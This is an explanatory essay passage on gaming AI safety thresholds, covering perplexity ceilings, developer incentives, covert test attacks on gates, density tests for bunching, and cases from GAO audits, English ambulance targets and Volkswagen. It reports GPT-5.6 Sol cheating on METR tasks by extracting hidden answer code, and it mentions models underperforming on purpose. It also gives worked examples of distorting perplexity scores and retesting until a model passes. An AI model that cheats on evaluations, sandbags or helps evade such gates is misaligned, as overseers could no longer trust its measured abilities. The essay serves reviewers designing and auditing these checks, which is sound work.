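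The training compute total doesn't include compute used to run the model. A model that can reason for an hour, or make a thousand attempts and keep the best, may do things it couldn't do in one quick answer, even though its training compute is the same.

Developers have commercial reasons to do all of this, since small models are cheaper to run and models that reason for longer are more useful. A compute threshold can therefore become misleading even if nobody is trying to evade it. Better training methods have the same effect, because they produce more ability from the same number of operations. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus and who, speaking personally, gave this as a reason to prefer perplexity to compute.

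### The proposed ceiling on perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes modern AI as mostly training one very large predictor and then drawing out what it can do.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a sample that was kept out of its training and, at each step, gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

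log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to that number. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, and a log-perplexity of about 0.69. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

OpenAI measures this on a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports the log-perplexities at which Pachocki saw new abilities. The middle column below gives the converted values, assuming natural logarithms.

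| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | Productive use of step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further major abilities, as yet unknown |

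The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) points out that the last row is an extrapolation, not the ceiling. Pachocki did not propose a number or a date. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not exceed it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning.

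He chose perplexity mainly because nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which level. A gate that tests for hacking can only catch hacking, whereas a limit on perplexity might also stop a model with a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to test for. The measure also works no matter how much of the research AI has done. Pachocki thinks AI could produce many rapid advances in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of data, as soon as 2027. He expects AI to help with safety research too, but probably not fast enough to keep up.

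Pachocki acknowledges several weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* quotes in full. Different developers use different training and test data, so their figures are hard to compare. Manheim, who helped define the four variants of Goodhart's law, noted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, with negative log-probabilities that add up to 100 for each. If one splits the file into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their log-perplexities are 1.00 and 0.77, so a naive limit of 0.80 would stop only the second model.

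This problem looks solvable. Microsoft tested one of its own models on OpenAI's data, split the text into tokens the same way, and reported a directly comparable result of 0.819. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that companies might need to measure bits per byte instead, which would not depend on how the text is split.

A more serious weakness is that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. thezvi observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and was far more capable. A ceiling based on perplexity alone could have let all of that progress through. Pachocki's phrase is "based on perplexity and other measurements", so the other measurements would have to detect the progress that perplexity misses.

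Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. Pachocki replies that it is useful because it signals that new abilities are coming. But thezvi questions how much of the jump in mathematics at 0.76 was due to perplexity, since everything else about the models was improving too. If something else caused the jump, limiting improvements in perplexity might not limit the dangerous abilities, which would be a case of causal Goodhart.

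Nobody knows the lowest log-perplexity that a model could reach. Some of the text is unpredictable, so the minimum is above zero. Near that minimum, Pachocki expects ever smaller improvements in the score to correspond to ever larger leaps in intelligence. Small measurement errors or distortions would then matter a great deal.

A developer could easily distort the score on purpose. Suppose a model has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and the agreed minimum is 0.70. During the test, the developer makes the model move 2% of its probability onto a nonsense token at every step. This multiplies the probability of each correct token by 0.98, which adds −ln 0.98, or about 0.02, to the log-perplexity. The model now scores 0.71 and appears to comply. After the test, the developer removes the nonsense token and the model performs as well as before.

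An inspector with access to the model would probably notice such a crude trick, but there are subtler ones. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Manheim's post, called perplexity "very Goodhartable" because a developer could surely raise it while barely harming the abilities the developer cared about. He preferred a cap on computing power. Manheim agreed that deliberately sabotaging a model's performance on a known dataset would be trivial, but thought that the perplexity of a pretrained model was still harder to game than most plausible alternatives. They may both be right, since perplexity could be better than the other measures and still require inspection.

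### The incentive not to declare a crossing

OpenAI has had good reason to measure its models' perplexity accurately, since it uses the figure to judge its research. A ceiling on capability would give it and every other developer a reason to want higher perplexity. The same problem arises whenever a company measures its own model and stands to lose from a bad result.

Suppose declaring that it has crossed a threshold would cost a developer D in delay and extra safeguards. If it stays silent, someone finds out with probability q, and discovery would cost it F in fines and lost reputation. A purely self-interested developer stays silent if q × F is less than D. With D at 10 and F at 40, it declares only if the chance of discovery is above 25%. If a delay would cost $50 million, a single fine of $1 million, the maximum for one violation in California, would not change its decision even if discovery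 were certain, unless it also faced reputational damage or some other penalty.

A developer can stay silent without lying. In the sample framework, a model with a true score of 21 should fail. But if random error has a standard deviation of 3, the model has about a 37% chance of scoring below 20 on one test, and about a 75% chance of doing so at least once in three independent tests. A developer that sincerely believes each failure was a fluke, and repeats the test each time, will usually get a pass. It could also put off the test, or commission another study whenever the evidence is unclear.

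The wording of a rule affects whether a developer can avoid safeguards by delaying a decision. If the rule requires safeguards only after the developer determines that a model has crossed the threshold, the developer can go without them for as long as it stays undecided. A rule can instead require safeguards until the developer has ruled out a crossing, which gives the developer a reason to find out. OpenAI's partial stop on Astra in August followed the second pattern, since the company acted when it could not rule out the Critical level.

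Companies don't always follow this incentive. OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level in September, although this brought burdensome restrictions, and Pachocki published the perplexity figures knowing that they would help competitors. Companies that stay silent don't always have something to hide, either. Anthropic had not published comparable figures, and thezvi suggests that securities law may be one reason. The company had recently sold shares to the public and was in a quiet period until 14 December. If it published a new figure, investors might ask why the prospectus had left it out.

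An outside measurer who loses nothing from the delay would have less reason to avoid a bad result. In his proposal, Pachocki doesn't specify who that would be, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Microsoft used OpenAI's test data, which shows that one company can supply the test for another, but Microsoft still reported its own score.

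## Test attacks on a gate

The models of gaming predict when a developer would want to game a gate, but they cannot show whether a particular gate would stop them. A reviewer can find that out by running a test attack, a deliberate attempt to get something through the gate that should not pass.

### Planning an attack

The attackers need a case that they already know should fail. If they submit a model of unknown danger and it passes, they can't tell whether the gate failed, because the model may be harmless. In the sample framework, a model passes if it solves fewer than 20 of 100 hazardous tasks. The attackers could replace these with 100 harmless tasks of similar difficulty and choose a model that reliably solves 60 of them. They would then try to get that model an official pass, and nobody would have to build a dangerous model for the test.

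Testers also have to decide what the attacker knows. An attack that uses only public information shows what a stranger could do. That is enough for testing a licensing office, but an AI gate needs a harder test because the person most likely to game it works for the developer and may have chosen the tasks. The attacker's budget also affects the result, since two people with a week and one attempt may fail where ten people with three months and unlimited attempts would succeed.

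The attackers and the gate's owner should agree in advance on what counts as a successful attack, such as obtaining a signed approval for release. Otherwise they may later dispute whether a near miss counts or whether a success was a fluke.

To protect bystanders, the plan should also bar the attackers from using real people's identities or touching other companies' systems. Somebody senior should know about the test and be able to call it off. In the sample framework, that person would cancel the pass before anyone could release the model. The owner needs time to fix a weakness before the attackers publish it.

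Submitting a few cases that deserve to pass is also useful, because a gate that refuses everyone would block every attack, and only those cases would reveal the problem.

### Covert tests of official gates

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has for years run tests like this without warning the officials who operate the gates. Kutz, Aloise and Cooney (2007) described one to a Senate subcommittee in *Nuclear Security*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses companies to use radioactive materials, for example in gauges for construction sites. After GAO warned in 2003 that terrorists might exploit weaknesses in the licensing process, the NRC gave its examiners new guidance. The subcommittee wanted to know whether the changes had worked.

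The investigators set up two companies that existed only on paper. In February 2007 they sent one application to the NRC and a nearly identical one to a state that does its own licensing. They used only public information, apart from a course in radiation safety. Nine days later an NRC examiner phoned to explain how to correct the application's faults. The company had no office, but the investigators promised to return their machines to its office between jobs. The NRC issued a genuine licence about four weeks after they applied. They then altered it to remove the limit on quantity, and two suppliers agreed to sell them machines that together contained a dangerous amount of radioactive material.

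The state's examiner also phoned, but she said she would visit the office before granting a licence, and the investigators withdrew their application. The two applications were almost the same, so the planned visit probably made the difference, which the successful application alone would not have shown. State policy required a visit, while the NRC's guidance listed it as something an examiner might consider.

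Kutz and colleagues did not buy any radioactive material because they were testing the licensing process, didn't think the expense was necessary to prove their point, and had nowhere safe to keep the machines containing it. They briefed the NRC on 1 June, six weeks before the hearing. The NRC suspended this type of licensing while it decided what to fix, and on 12 June it issued interim guidance on when to visit or meet a new applicant.

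GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes a later test with a larger budget. By then the NRC had told its own staff and the states to visit every unknown applicant, so the investigators created three companies and leased empty premises for each. They did not try to make the premises look like working businesses. In two cases, the official who visited asked enough questions to stop the application. In the third, the official accepted the company's assurances, and the investigators got a licence. Suppliers again agreed to sell them more material than the licence allowed, this time enough to reach a more dangerous category.

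Duncan White, a health physicist at the NRC, pointed out in the agency's reply that GAO had succeeded in only one of its three attempts (White, 2016). Two officials did do their job, but three attempts are too few to estimate reliably how often the gate fails. If they were a random sample, the result would be consistent with a success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91% at the 95% confidence level. An attacker also needs only one licence, and might have done better than GAO by furnishing the premises. The most useful finding was that an official could carry out the required visit and still miss an obvious fake. The NRC then planned training on how to examine applicants during visits, and it updated its guidance on the visits in 2019.

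GAO has used fictitious people more often to test the federal health insurance marketplace, where Americans can buy private plans with a government subsidy. GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) gives preliminary results from the latest round. In October 2024 investigators applied on behalf of four invented people, using Social Security numbers the government had never issued. All four received fully subsidised insurance for the rest of the year, at a cost of about $2,350 a month.

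For 2025, GAO prepared 20 fictitious applicants, including the first four. The marketplace initially approved 19, and GAO abandoned the other application after an insurance broker stopped replying. The marketplace later cancelled one applicant's insurance for lack of citizenship documents. The other 18 were still insured in September 2025, with subsidies totalling more than $10,000 a month. GAO's tests for 2014 to 2016 had broadly similar results.

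The first four applications show where the gate failed. Two of the invented people applied through the website and failed its identity check, which asks questions based on a person's credit history. They then sent fictitious documents, and the marketplace let them continue. The other two applied through brokers, whose software flagged their Social Security numbers as unverified. The brokers phoned the marketplace's call centre and got the applications through anyway. The marketplace said it had confirmed one applicant's income from documents, although GAO had sent none.

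In all four cases, an automatic check detected a problem and a later step overrode it. A reviewer who had tested only the automatic checks might have concluded that the gate worked. The same could happen at an AI developer if a test correctly flagged a model but a manager could clear it based on a document that nobody had verified.

GAO's *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2026) looked at brokers again in July and recommended stronger controls, such as one-time passcodes. Some state marketplaces already use these to confirm that a customer has agreed to a broker's actions. A passcode would help protect a real customer from a dishonest broker, but it might do little to stop fraud that uses an invented customer with a phone.

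The marketplace approved nearly all the fake applicants in GAO's test, which shows what tends to happen to a fake applicant. The number of people who got insurance improperly also depends on how many tried, so the test doesn't show what share of the marketplace's customers are fake. GAO warns that its results can't be generalised to everyone who enrols.

Fake applicants also can't show how many honest people a stricter gate would exclude. In autumn 2026 the government announced that it had removed 760,000 people from these insurance plans, claiming fraud and improper enrolment. According to KFF Health News' *After Booting 760K People From ACA Plans*, the government has since reinstated a small number whose insurance it should not have cancelled. Policy experts told the outlet that others may have lost their insurance because they missed a letter or a phone call, but nobody outside the government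 can yet say how many.

John Bohannon, a science journalist, ran a much larger test on scientific journals, which are supposed to keep out bad research through expert review. *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?*, published in *Science* in 2013, describes how he sent a fake paper to 304 open-access journals, which are free to read and often charge authors a fee. The paper claimed that a substance from a lichen slowed the growth of cancer cells. Its experiments had flaws that a competent reviewer should have spotted, such as a graph that contradicted the text. Bohannon invented the authors and their institutions, and used a computer program to vary the lichen, the substance and the type of cancer, so the journals received different versions of much the same paper.

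By the time Bohannon published his results, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. The other 49 had either not decided or appeared to be defunct. About 62% of the journals that reached a decision accepted the paper. Bohannon withdrew it after each acceptance to keep it out of the scientific record.

He tested enough journals to estimate a failure rate, which GAO could not do with three licence applications. But that rate applies only to one crude fake and one selection of journals, many of which came from a list of publishers already suspected of taking fees without doing proper reviews. He also sent nothing to subscription journals, so his results cannot show that open-access journals are worse, although people often cite the study as evidence that they are.

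### Attacks on AI measurements

A company can also beat a test by taking it many times and reporting only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined this practice at Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The Arena turns the votes into scores with a statistical model that assumes the results are an unbiased sample. But it let a few companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period studied.

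In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its contests against the lower-scoring model. The researchers then ran what amounts to a test attack by submitting several private versions to the real Arena. They found that choosing among versions can give a company an advantage even when the underlying models are identical.

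A developer can also get a model that should fail through the sample framework's gate by retesting it until it passes by luck. A reviewer could exploit this by submitting ten identical copies under different names. The rule could require developers to register every version before testing and report all the scores. A reviewer would then have to check whether anyone could test an unregistered version in private.

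A single set of tests can yield very different scores, as METR (2026) found in June when it tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test included over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

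METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the results with them left out and with them counted as successes.

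Suppose a gate allows release only if a model's time horizon is below a fixed limit. The table shows METR's results and what would happen under two limits invented for this example, 48 hours and 100 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Limit of 48 hours | Limit of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Passes | Passes |
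| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Fails | Passes |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Fails | Fails |

The same model with the same recorded attempts could therefore pass or fail depending on a choice that the gate's author may never have considered. With a limit of 24 hours, the usual scoring would give a pass, but its interval of 5 to 40 hours includes the limit. The middle interval extends beyond five years of full-time work, mainly because leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

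If a model finds the answer hidden in a test, counting the attempt as a success exaggerates its ability, because it hasn't shown that it could do the same work where no such answer exists. But counting the attempt as a failure may understate that ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had found no shortcut. The usual method also depends on METR catching the cheating, since any it missed would count as success. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. A model may also underperform on purpose, in which case its score understates what it can do.

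METR did not consider any of the three values robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, because the long-term trend and other test scores suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That conclusion may well be right, and the case shows why OpenAI's framework lets people weigh several kinds of evidence. A gate with one fixed score, like the one in the sample framework, could not have settled the question reliably. But the other test scores came from OpenAI, whose model METR was judging.

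OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement. METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result, and that it understood the review as a check for confidential information. But it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information. Anyone planning a test attack on a developer's gate should settle in advance who can stop publication.

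When a gate relies on a score, a reviewer can ask the tester to recalculate the score under every defensible way of treating cheating, failed runs and missing data. If the gate's decision changes with the method, the rule needs to specify which method to use before the next test, when nobody yet knows which one would favour the developer.

### What a failed attack shows

Developers may want to treat a failed attack as a reason to go ahead, as with the tests OpenAI ran before it restarted training. The weight a failed attack deserves depends on how the attackers chose their attempts.

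Suppose a team draws 300 attempts at random from everything an attacker might try, and none succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − p)^300. This is 5% when p is about 0.99%, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. When none of n attempts succeeds, this upper bound is roughly 3/n, which gives about 10% for 30 attempts and 0.1% for 3,000.

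Even a 1% success rate for attacks may be too high. If an attacker can try 100 times and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. A gate that allows unlimited attempts needs a much lower rate than one that allows a single attempt each year.

Testing a gate with random attacks can understate the risk from real attackers, who do not choose at random. Suppose there are 1,000 possible attacks, and only one works, but it works every time. A team that makes 300 random picks has about a 74% chance of missing it. The team would then report a success rate below 1%, which is correct for random attempts, since the true rate is 0.1%. But an attacker who worked out the right method, or learned it from someone else, would succeed every time.

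GAO's investigators adapted in this way. In 2007 they corrected their application after the NRC's examiner told them what was missing, and in 2016 they leased premises because they could expect a visit. If GAO had instead sent the NRC hundreds of applications with the same mistakes, and the NRC had refused them all, the refusals would have been little evidence of how the NRC would treat the corrected one.

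A failed attack is better evidence that a gate works if the attackers knew how the gate was built and could learn from each attempt. The test report should state who the attackers were, what they knew, how long they had and what they tried. Two months of failed attacks by six specialists with full access are more informative than 10,000 failed automated attempts, which may all have been variations on the same idea.

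The gate's owner can also check the attackers' skill by secretly planting a weakness. If the attackers miss it, their failure to find anything else isn't very reassuring. Finding it is some evidence of competence, at least for weaknesses of that kind. The owner must remove the planted weakness after the test.

### Estimating the loopholes that nobody found

When two teams look for loopholes separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of how many loopholes both have missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has marks.

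Suppose team A finds 12 loopholes in a framework and team B finds 10, with 6 in common. Team B found 6 of team A's 12, or half. If it also found half of all the loopholes, its 10 imply a total of 20. In general, the estimate is

N = (a × b) / m

where a and b are the numbers that the two teams found and m is the number in common. Here that is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different loopholes, which leaves an estimated 4 that neither found.

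With such small numbers, the estimate is very uncertain. If the teams had 5 loopholes in common instead of 6, the estimate of unfound loopholes would rise from 4 to 7, and with 7 in common it would fall to about 2. A dispute over whether two findings are the same loophole could change the estimate by that much.

The method assumes that team B was no more likely to find the loopholes team A found than the ones team A missed. This assumption usually fails because some loopholes are easier to spot than others. Suppose a framework has 10 obvious loopholes, which each team has an 80% chance of finding, and 30 subtle ones, which each team has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each team will find 11 loopholes, with about 6.7 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 18, when the true number is 40. The teams would think they had together missed about 3 loopholes, but they would have missed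 about 25.

Teams with the same training or checklist also make the estimate too low, because they tend to find the same things. Dividing the work makes it too high. If one team concentrates on the gates and the other on the pause rules, their findings will overlap little, even if together they find nearly everything.

A reviewer should therefore choose two teams with different backgrounds, such as tax law and security engineering, give both the whole framework, and keep them apart until they have finished. Even then, it is safer to treat the 4 unfound loopholes as a likely minimum. If both teams return the same 12 loopholes, the formula gives a total of 12 with none unfound, even if both worked from the same checklist and missed everything that wasn't on it.

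## Signs of gaming in the records of working rules

Once a rule has been in force for some time, a reviewer can look for gaming in its records without staging an attack. The reviewer can check for bunching, the economists' term for cases piling up on the favourable side of a threshold. The reviewer can also measure the same thing independently, without warning the people who report the official figure.

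### A pile-up at eight minutes

English ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of category A calls, which might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. Suppose one service has records of 10,000 such calls. Response times vary with traffic and distance, so the number of calls should change only gradually from one minute of response time to the next. A smooth trend predicts 620 calls in the minute before the limit and 580 in the minute after, but the records show 900 and 300.

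There are 280 too many calls before the limit and 280 too few after it. Chance would usually change a count of about 600 by only 25 or so, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. Because the surplus equals the shortfall, about 280 calls seem to have moved from after the limit to before it. If staff had instead downgraded 280 late calls to a less urgent category, those calls would have left the records altogether, and the counts would be 620 and 300. If 7,300 of 10,000 calls would otherwise have been on time, the 280 calls raise the service's result from 73% to 75.8%, which could easily decide whether it meets its target.

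Staff may have changed the recorded times of late arrivals, or crews may have hurried and arrived in time. Either would produce the same two counts, so the reviewer needs a record that staff can't easily edit, such as satellite tracking of the vehicles or the computer's log of changes. If the tracker shows an ambulance arriving after 8 minutes 30 seconds and the official record says 7 minutes 55 seconds, the official record is wrong.

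Without such a record, the shape of the pile-up gives a weaker clue. Someone who alters recorded times will mostly pick calls just over the limit and may put them all at 7:59. Crews can't control their arrival to the second, so hurrying should spread the extra calls over a wider range. It should also shorten some calls that would have taken ten or eleven minutes. But a dispatcher who gives priority to calls close to the limit could produce a fairly sharp edge without altering any times.

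### What inspectors found in England

The real records had similar pile-ups. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, report that the health service's inspectorate found one ambulance service had "corrected" response times of over eight minutes to less than eight. The inspectorate then reanalysed the data for all English services and found such corrections in around a third of them.

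Where there was a clear break at eight minutes, the inspectors fitted a line to the number of calls at each time from 7:01 to 8:00 and used it to predict how many calls would fall between 8:01 and 9:00. In most services where they judged the break significant, the actual number was outside the 95% prediction interval.

This is a reasonable way to find a break, but it can exaggerate the size of the problem because the retimed calls inflate the count for the minute used in the prediction. In the example above, a line through the inflated 900 might predict about 840 calls in the next minute, so 540 would appear to be missing instead of 280. A reviewer can avoid this by fitting the trend to calls further from the limit on both sides.

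One service had a spike at every whole minute because its staff had entered many of the times by hand and rounded them. This was poor record-keeping, not gaming. A reviewer who finds a spike at eight minutes should also check six, seven and nine, where nobody gains from a spike.

Some kinds of gaming leave no spike in the recorded times. In 2006, after whistle-blowers came forward, an audit found that six of the 31 services had not recorded their response times accurately. Some hadn't started the clock as soon as an emergency call came in. If a service starts the clock a minute late on every call, all its recorded times shrink by a minute and the distribution stays smooth.

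Exposure does not necessarily stop the gaming either. The inspectorate had named Wiltshire's ambulance service as one of the worst offenders. A later audit found that its control-room staff had manually changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006.

### The density test

The economist Justin McCrary developed a formal test for a break like this. As McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, explains, the tester first sorts the cases into narrow bins, none of which straddles the threshold. The tester then fits a smooth curve to the bins on each side separately, giving most weight to those nearest the threshold, and compares the heights of the two curves where they reach it. If f₋ is the height just before the threshold and f₊ the height just after, the size of the jump is

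θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋

which is zero if there is no jump. Its standard error is approximately

√[(24/5) × (1/(n·h·f₊) + 1/(n·h·f₋))]

where n is the number of cases and h is how far from the threshold the curves draw on data. Each product n·h·f is roughly the number of cases within that distance on one side. If h is one minute and the ambulance calls are spread evenly within each minute, the two numbers are 300 and 900. Then θ = ln(300/900) = −1.10, with a standard error of about 0.15. The jump is more than seven standard errors from zero.

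McCrary tried the test on elections to the US House of Representatives, where coordinating enough voters to produce a narrow win would be very difficult, and found no significant jump at the threshold for winning. He then applied it to House votes on bills from 1857 to 2004 and found strong evidence of a jump. This can happen without any miscounting, because representatives can trade votes and the bills most likely to reach the floor are those expected to pass narrowly. An AI developer could produce the same pattern by submitting a model to a gate only when it expects the model to pass.

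The test works only if people push cases mainly in one direction. McCrary imagines teachers who adjust pupils' marks to decide who attends summer school. They fail some pupils who would benefit from it and pass an equal number who would not, so the changes cancel out and the test detects nothing.

Bunching can also be legal. In France, many labour laws apply only to firms with 50 or more employees, and firms cluster just below that number. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and estimates that these laws burden firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would. A firm can stay at 49 employees without falsifying anything, by turning down work or not replacing people who leave. The cluster shows that the threshold affects firms, but a reviewer would need payroll records to find out whether any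 had more employees than they declared.

### Measuring again without notice

Hospital emergency departments in England had a target of four hours from a patient's arrival to admission, transfer or discharge. Bevan and Hood (2006) report in *What's Measured Is What Matters* that Locker and Mason found a peak in departures at four hours, though a much less dramatic one than in the ambulance data. *Whiling away the hours in A&E*, by Straight Statistics, looked at figures for 2007–08 and found that some hospitals treated most patients well before the deadline, while others treated a substantial proportion in the last ten minutes. Much of this peak could be genuine, since staff can watch the clock and admit a patient after 3 hours 55 minutes.

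Patient surveys provided a second measure. Official figures for 2004/05 showed that 96% of patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of surveyed patients reported this. Gaming may not explain the whole gap, because patients may misremember how long they stayed, and those with the worst experiences may be more likely to reply.

People can game a measurement more easily when they know when it will happen. Surveys by the British Medical Association found that hospitals widely drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations for the period when the government measured their performance. A hospital's figures for that period could be accurate and still be a poor guide to the rest of the year. Bevan and Hood recommend random visits for this reason, and compare them to speed cameras that drivers know about but can't be sure are switched on.

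An independent check can also separate gaming from ordinary mistakes. In 2002 the Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, spot-checked waiting-list figures at 41 hospital trusts. It found reporting errors at 19 but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three.

Volkswagen's is the best-known case of an independent measurement exposing a rigged test. US regulators tested new cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a published driving pattern. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drive them on ordinary roads in California. The researchers also drove one of the cars, a Volkswagen Passat, to Seattle and back.

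| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, compared with the US limit |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Generally at or below the limit, except on hilly rural roads |

Both Volkswagens met the limit when the researchers tested them on rollers. Road driving can be harder on an engine than the laboratory test, so a gap between the two results doesn't prove cheating. But the BMW, also a diesel, stayed near the limit on the same kinds of road, which made the Volkswagen results much more suspicious. Volkswagen admitted the cause only after more than a year of questions from regulators. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company had installed software that recognised the laboratory test and ran the emission controls fully only during it. About half a million cars in the United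 States had the software.

A density test on Volkswagen's laboratory results would probably have missed the cheating, because the software lowered emissions throughout the test rather than moving a few failing results just inside the limit.

### Honest effort

A pile-up of response times just inside the limit may also mean that the target made ambulance crews hurry, as it was supposed to. The English evidence partly supports this reading. Only three ambulance services met the eight-minute target in 2000–01, the year before the government began to include them in its public star ratings, but 26 of 31 met it in 2004–05. The inspectorate estimated that "corrections" had improved a service's figures by at most 6%, while some services had gained as much as 20% since 1999. Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland adopted the same target without the public ratings, and their services reached less than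 60% of the calls it covered within eight minutes.

Emergency departments seem to have improved too. *Emergency department crowding*, a review of research, includes a study of 735,588 visits to 15 English hospitals over four years. The share of patients who left within four hours rose from 83.9% to 96.3%, and the median stay of those admitted to hospital fell by 25 minutes. In the patient surveys, the share reporting a stay of under four hours also rose, from 69% in 2002/03 to 77% in 2004/05.

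The same target can produce both real improvement and false records, so a reviewer should estimate how much of each it produced. Bevan and Hamblin suggest comparing ambulance response times with a result that matters to patients, such as how often crews restart a patient's heart after a cardiac arrest. If reported times fell but that rate didn't rise, somebody should ask how the service achieved the faster times.

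Honest efforts to meet a target can also cause harm that the target doesn't measure. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. Bevan and Hood report that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Neither a density test nor a second measurement of waiting times for new patients would have detected this harm.

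### Too few AI models

Nobody appears to have published a density test of AI models around a compute or capability threshold in 2025 or 2026. The closest work is *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which counts models above two compute thresholds but doesn't test for bunching below them. In April 2025 there were about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold, and two above 10^26. The paper's median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 models above the lower threshold and 81 above the higher one.

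Only models close to a threshold help a density test. Suppose ten models are just below 10^25 and five just above. That is half as many above as below, which looks suspicious. But McCrary's formula gives θ = −0.69 with a standard error of 1.2, so the 95% interval runs from a 95% drop at the threshold to a fivefold rise. (The formula is only a rough guide with so few cases. The smallest samples in McCrary's simulations had 1,000.)

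A simpler test shows the same problem. Assume that without gaming, a model near the threshold is equally likely to be on either side, and that gaming makes it twice as likely to be below the threshold as above it. The table shows how many models would have to be below the threshold for a reviewer to reject chance as the explanation at the 5% level, and how often the reviewer would detect gaming this way.

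| Models near the threshold | Number below needed to reject chance | Chance of detecting the gaming |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 | 21% |
| 30 | 20 | 58% |
| 150 | 86 | 99% |

With 15 models, the reviewer would miss this fairly strong gaming about four times in five. A developer could then cite the result as evidence that nothing was wrong. Economists often make the same mistake of treating a failure to detect manipulation as evidence that there was none, even with much more data. In *Manipulation Tests in Regression Discontinuity Design*, Fitzgerald (2024) ran 45 density tests with data from 36 published papers, and over 44% of the tests could not rule out a 50% jump at the threshold. He recommends deciding in advance how large a jump would be acceptable, then testing whether the data can exclude anything larger.

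Outsiders often have to estimate a model's training compute, which makes the test weaker still. If the estimates can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, a model that took 9 × 10^24 operations could be estimated at anywhere from 4.5 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25. Errors that large would make even a sharp drop in the number of models at 10^25 look gradual.

### Records that would help

With so few models, a reviewer could learn more from the history of each one. For a compute threshold, the developer would need to record a dated plan for every training run, the compute used, and the reason for any change, including for models it never released. If a developer planned a run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations and stopped at 9.8 × 10^24, the reviewer could ask why. The developer might have legitimately decided to stay below the threshold, as a French firm might decide to stay at 49 employees, or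 it might have continued the training under another name.

For a capability threshold, the reviewer would need every test score, including those from repeated and discarded runs, with the model version and settings used. In the sample framework, where a score of 20 fails, the reviewer might find a cluster at 18 and 19 among hundreds of recorded scores. If those scores came from repeated tests of one model, the reviewer would learn more about that developer than about the industry.

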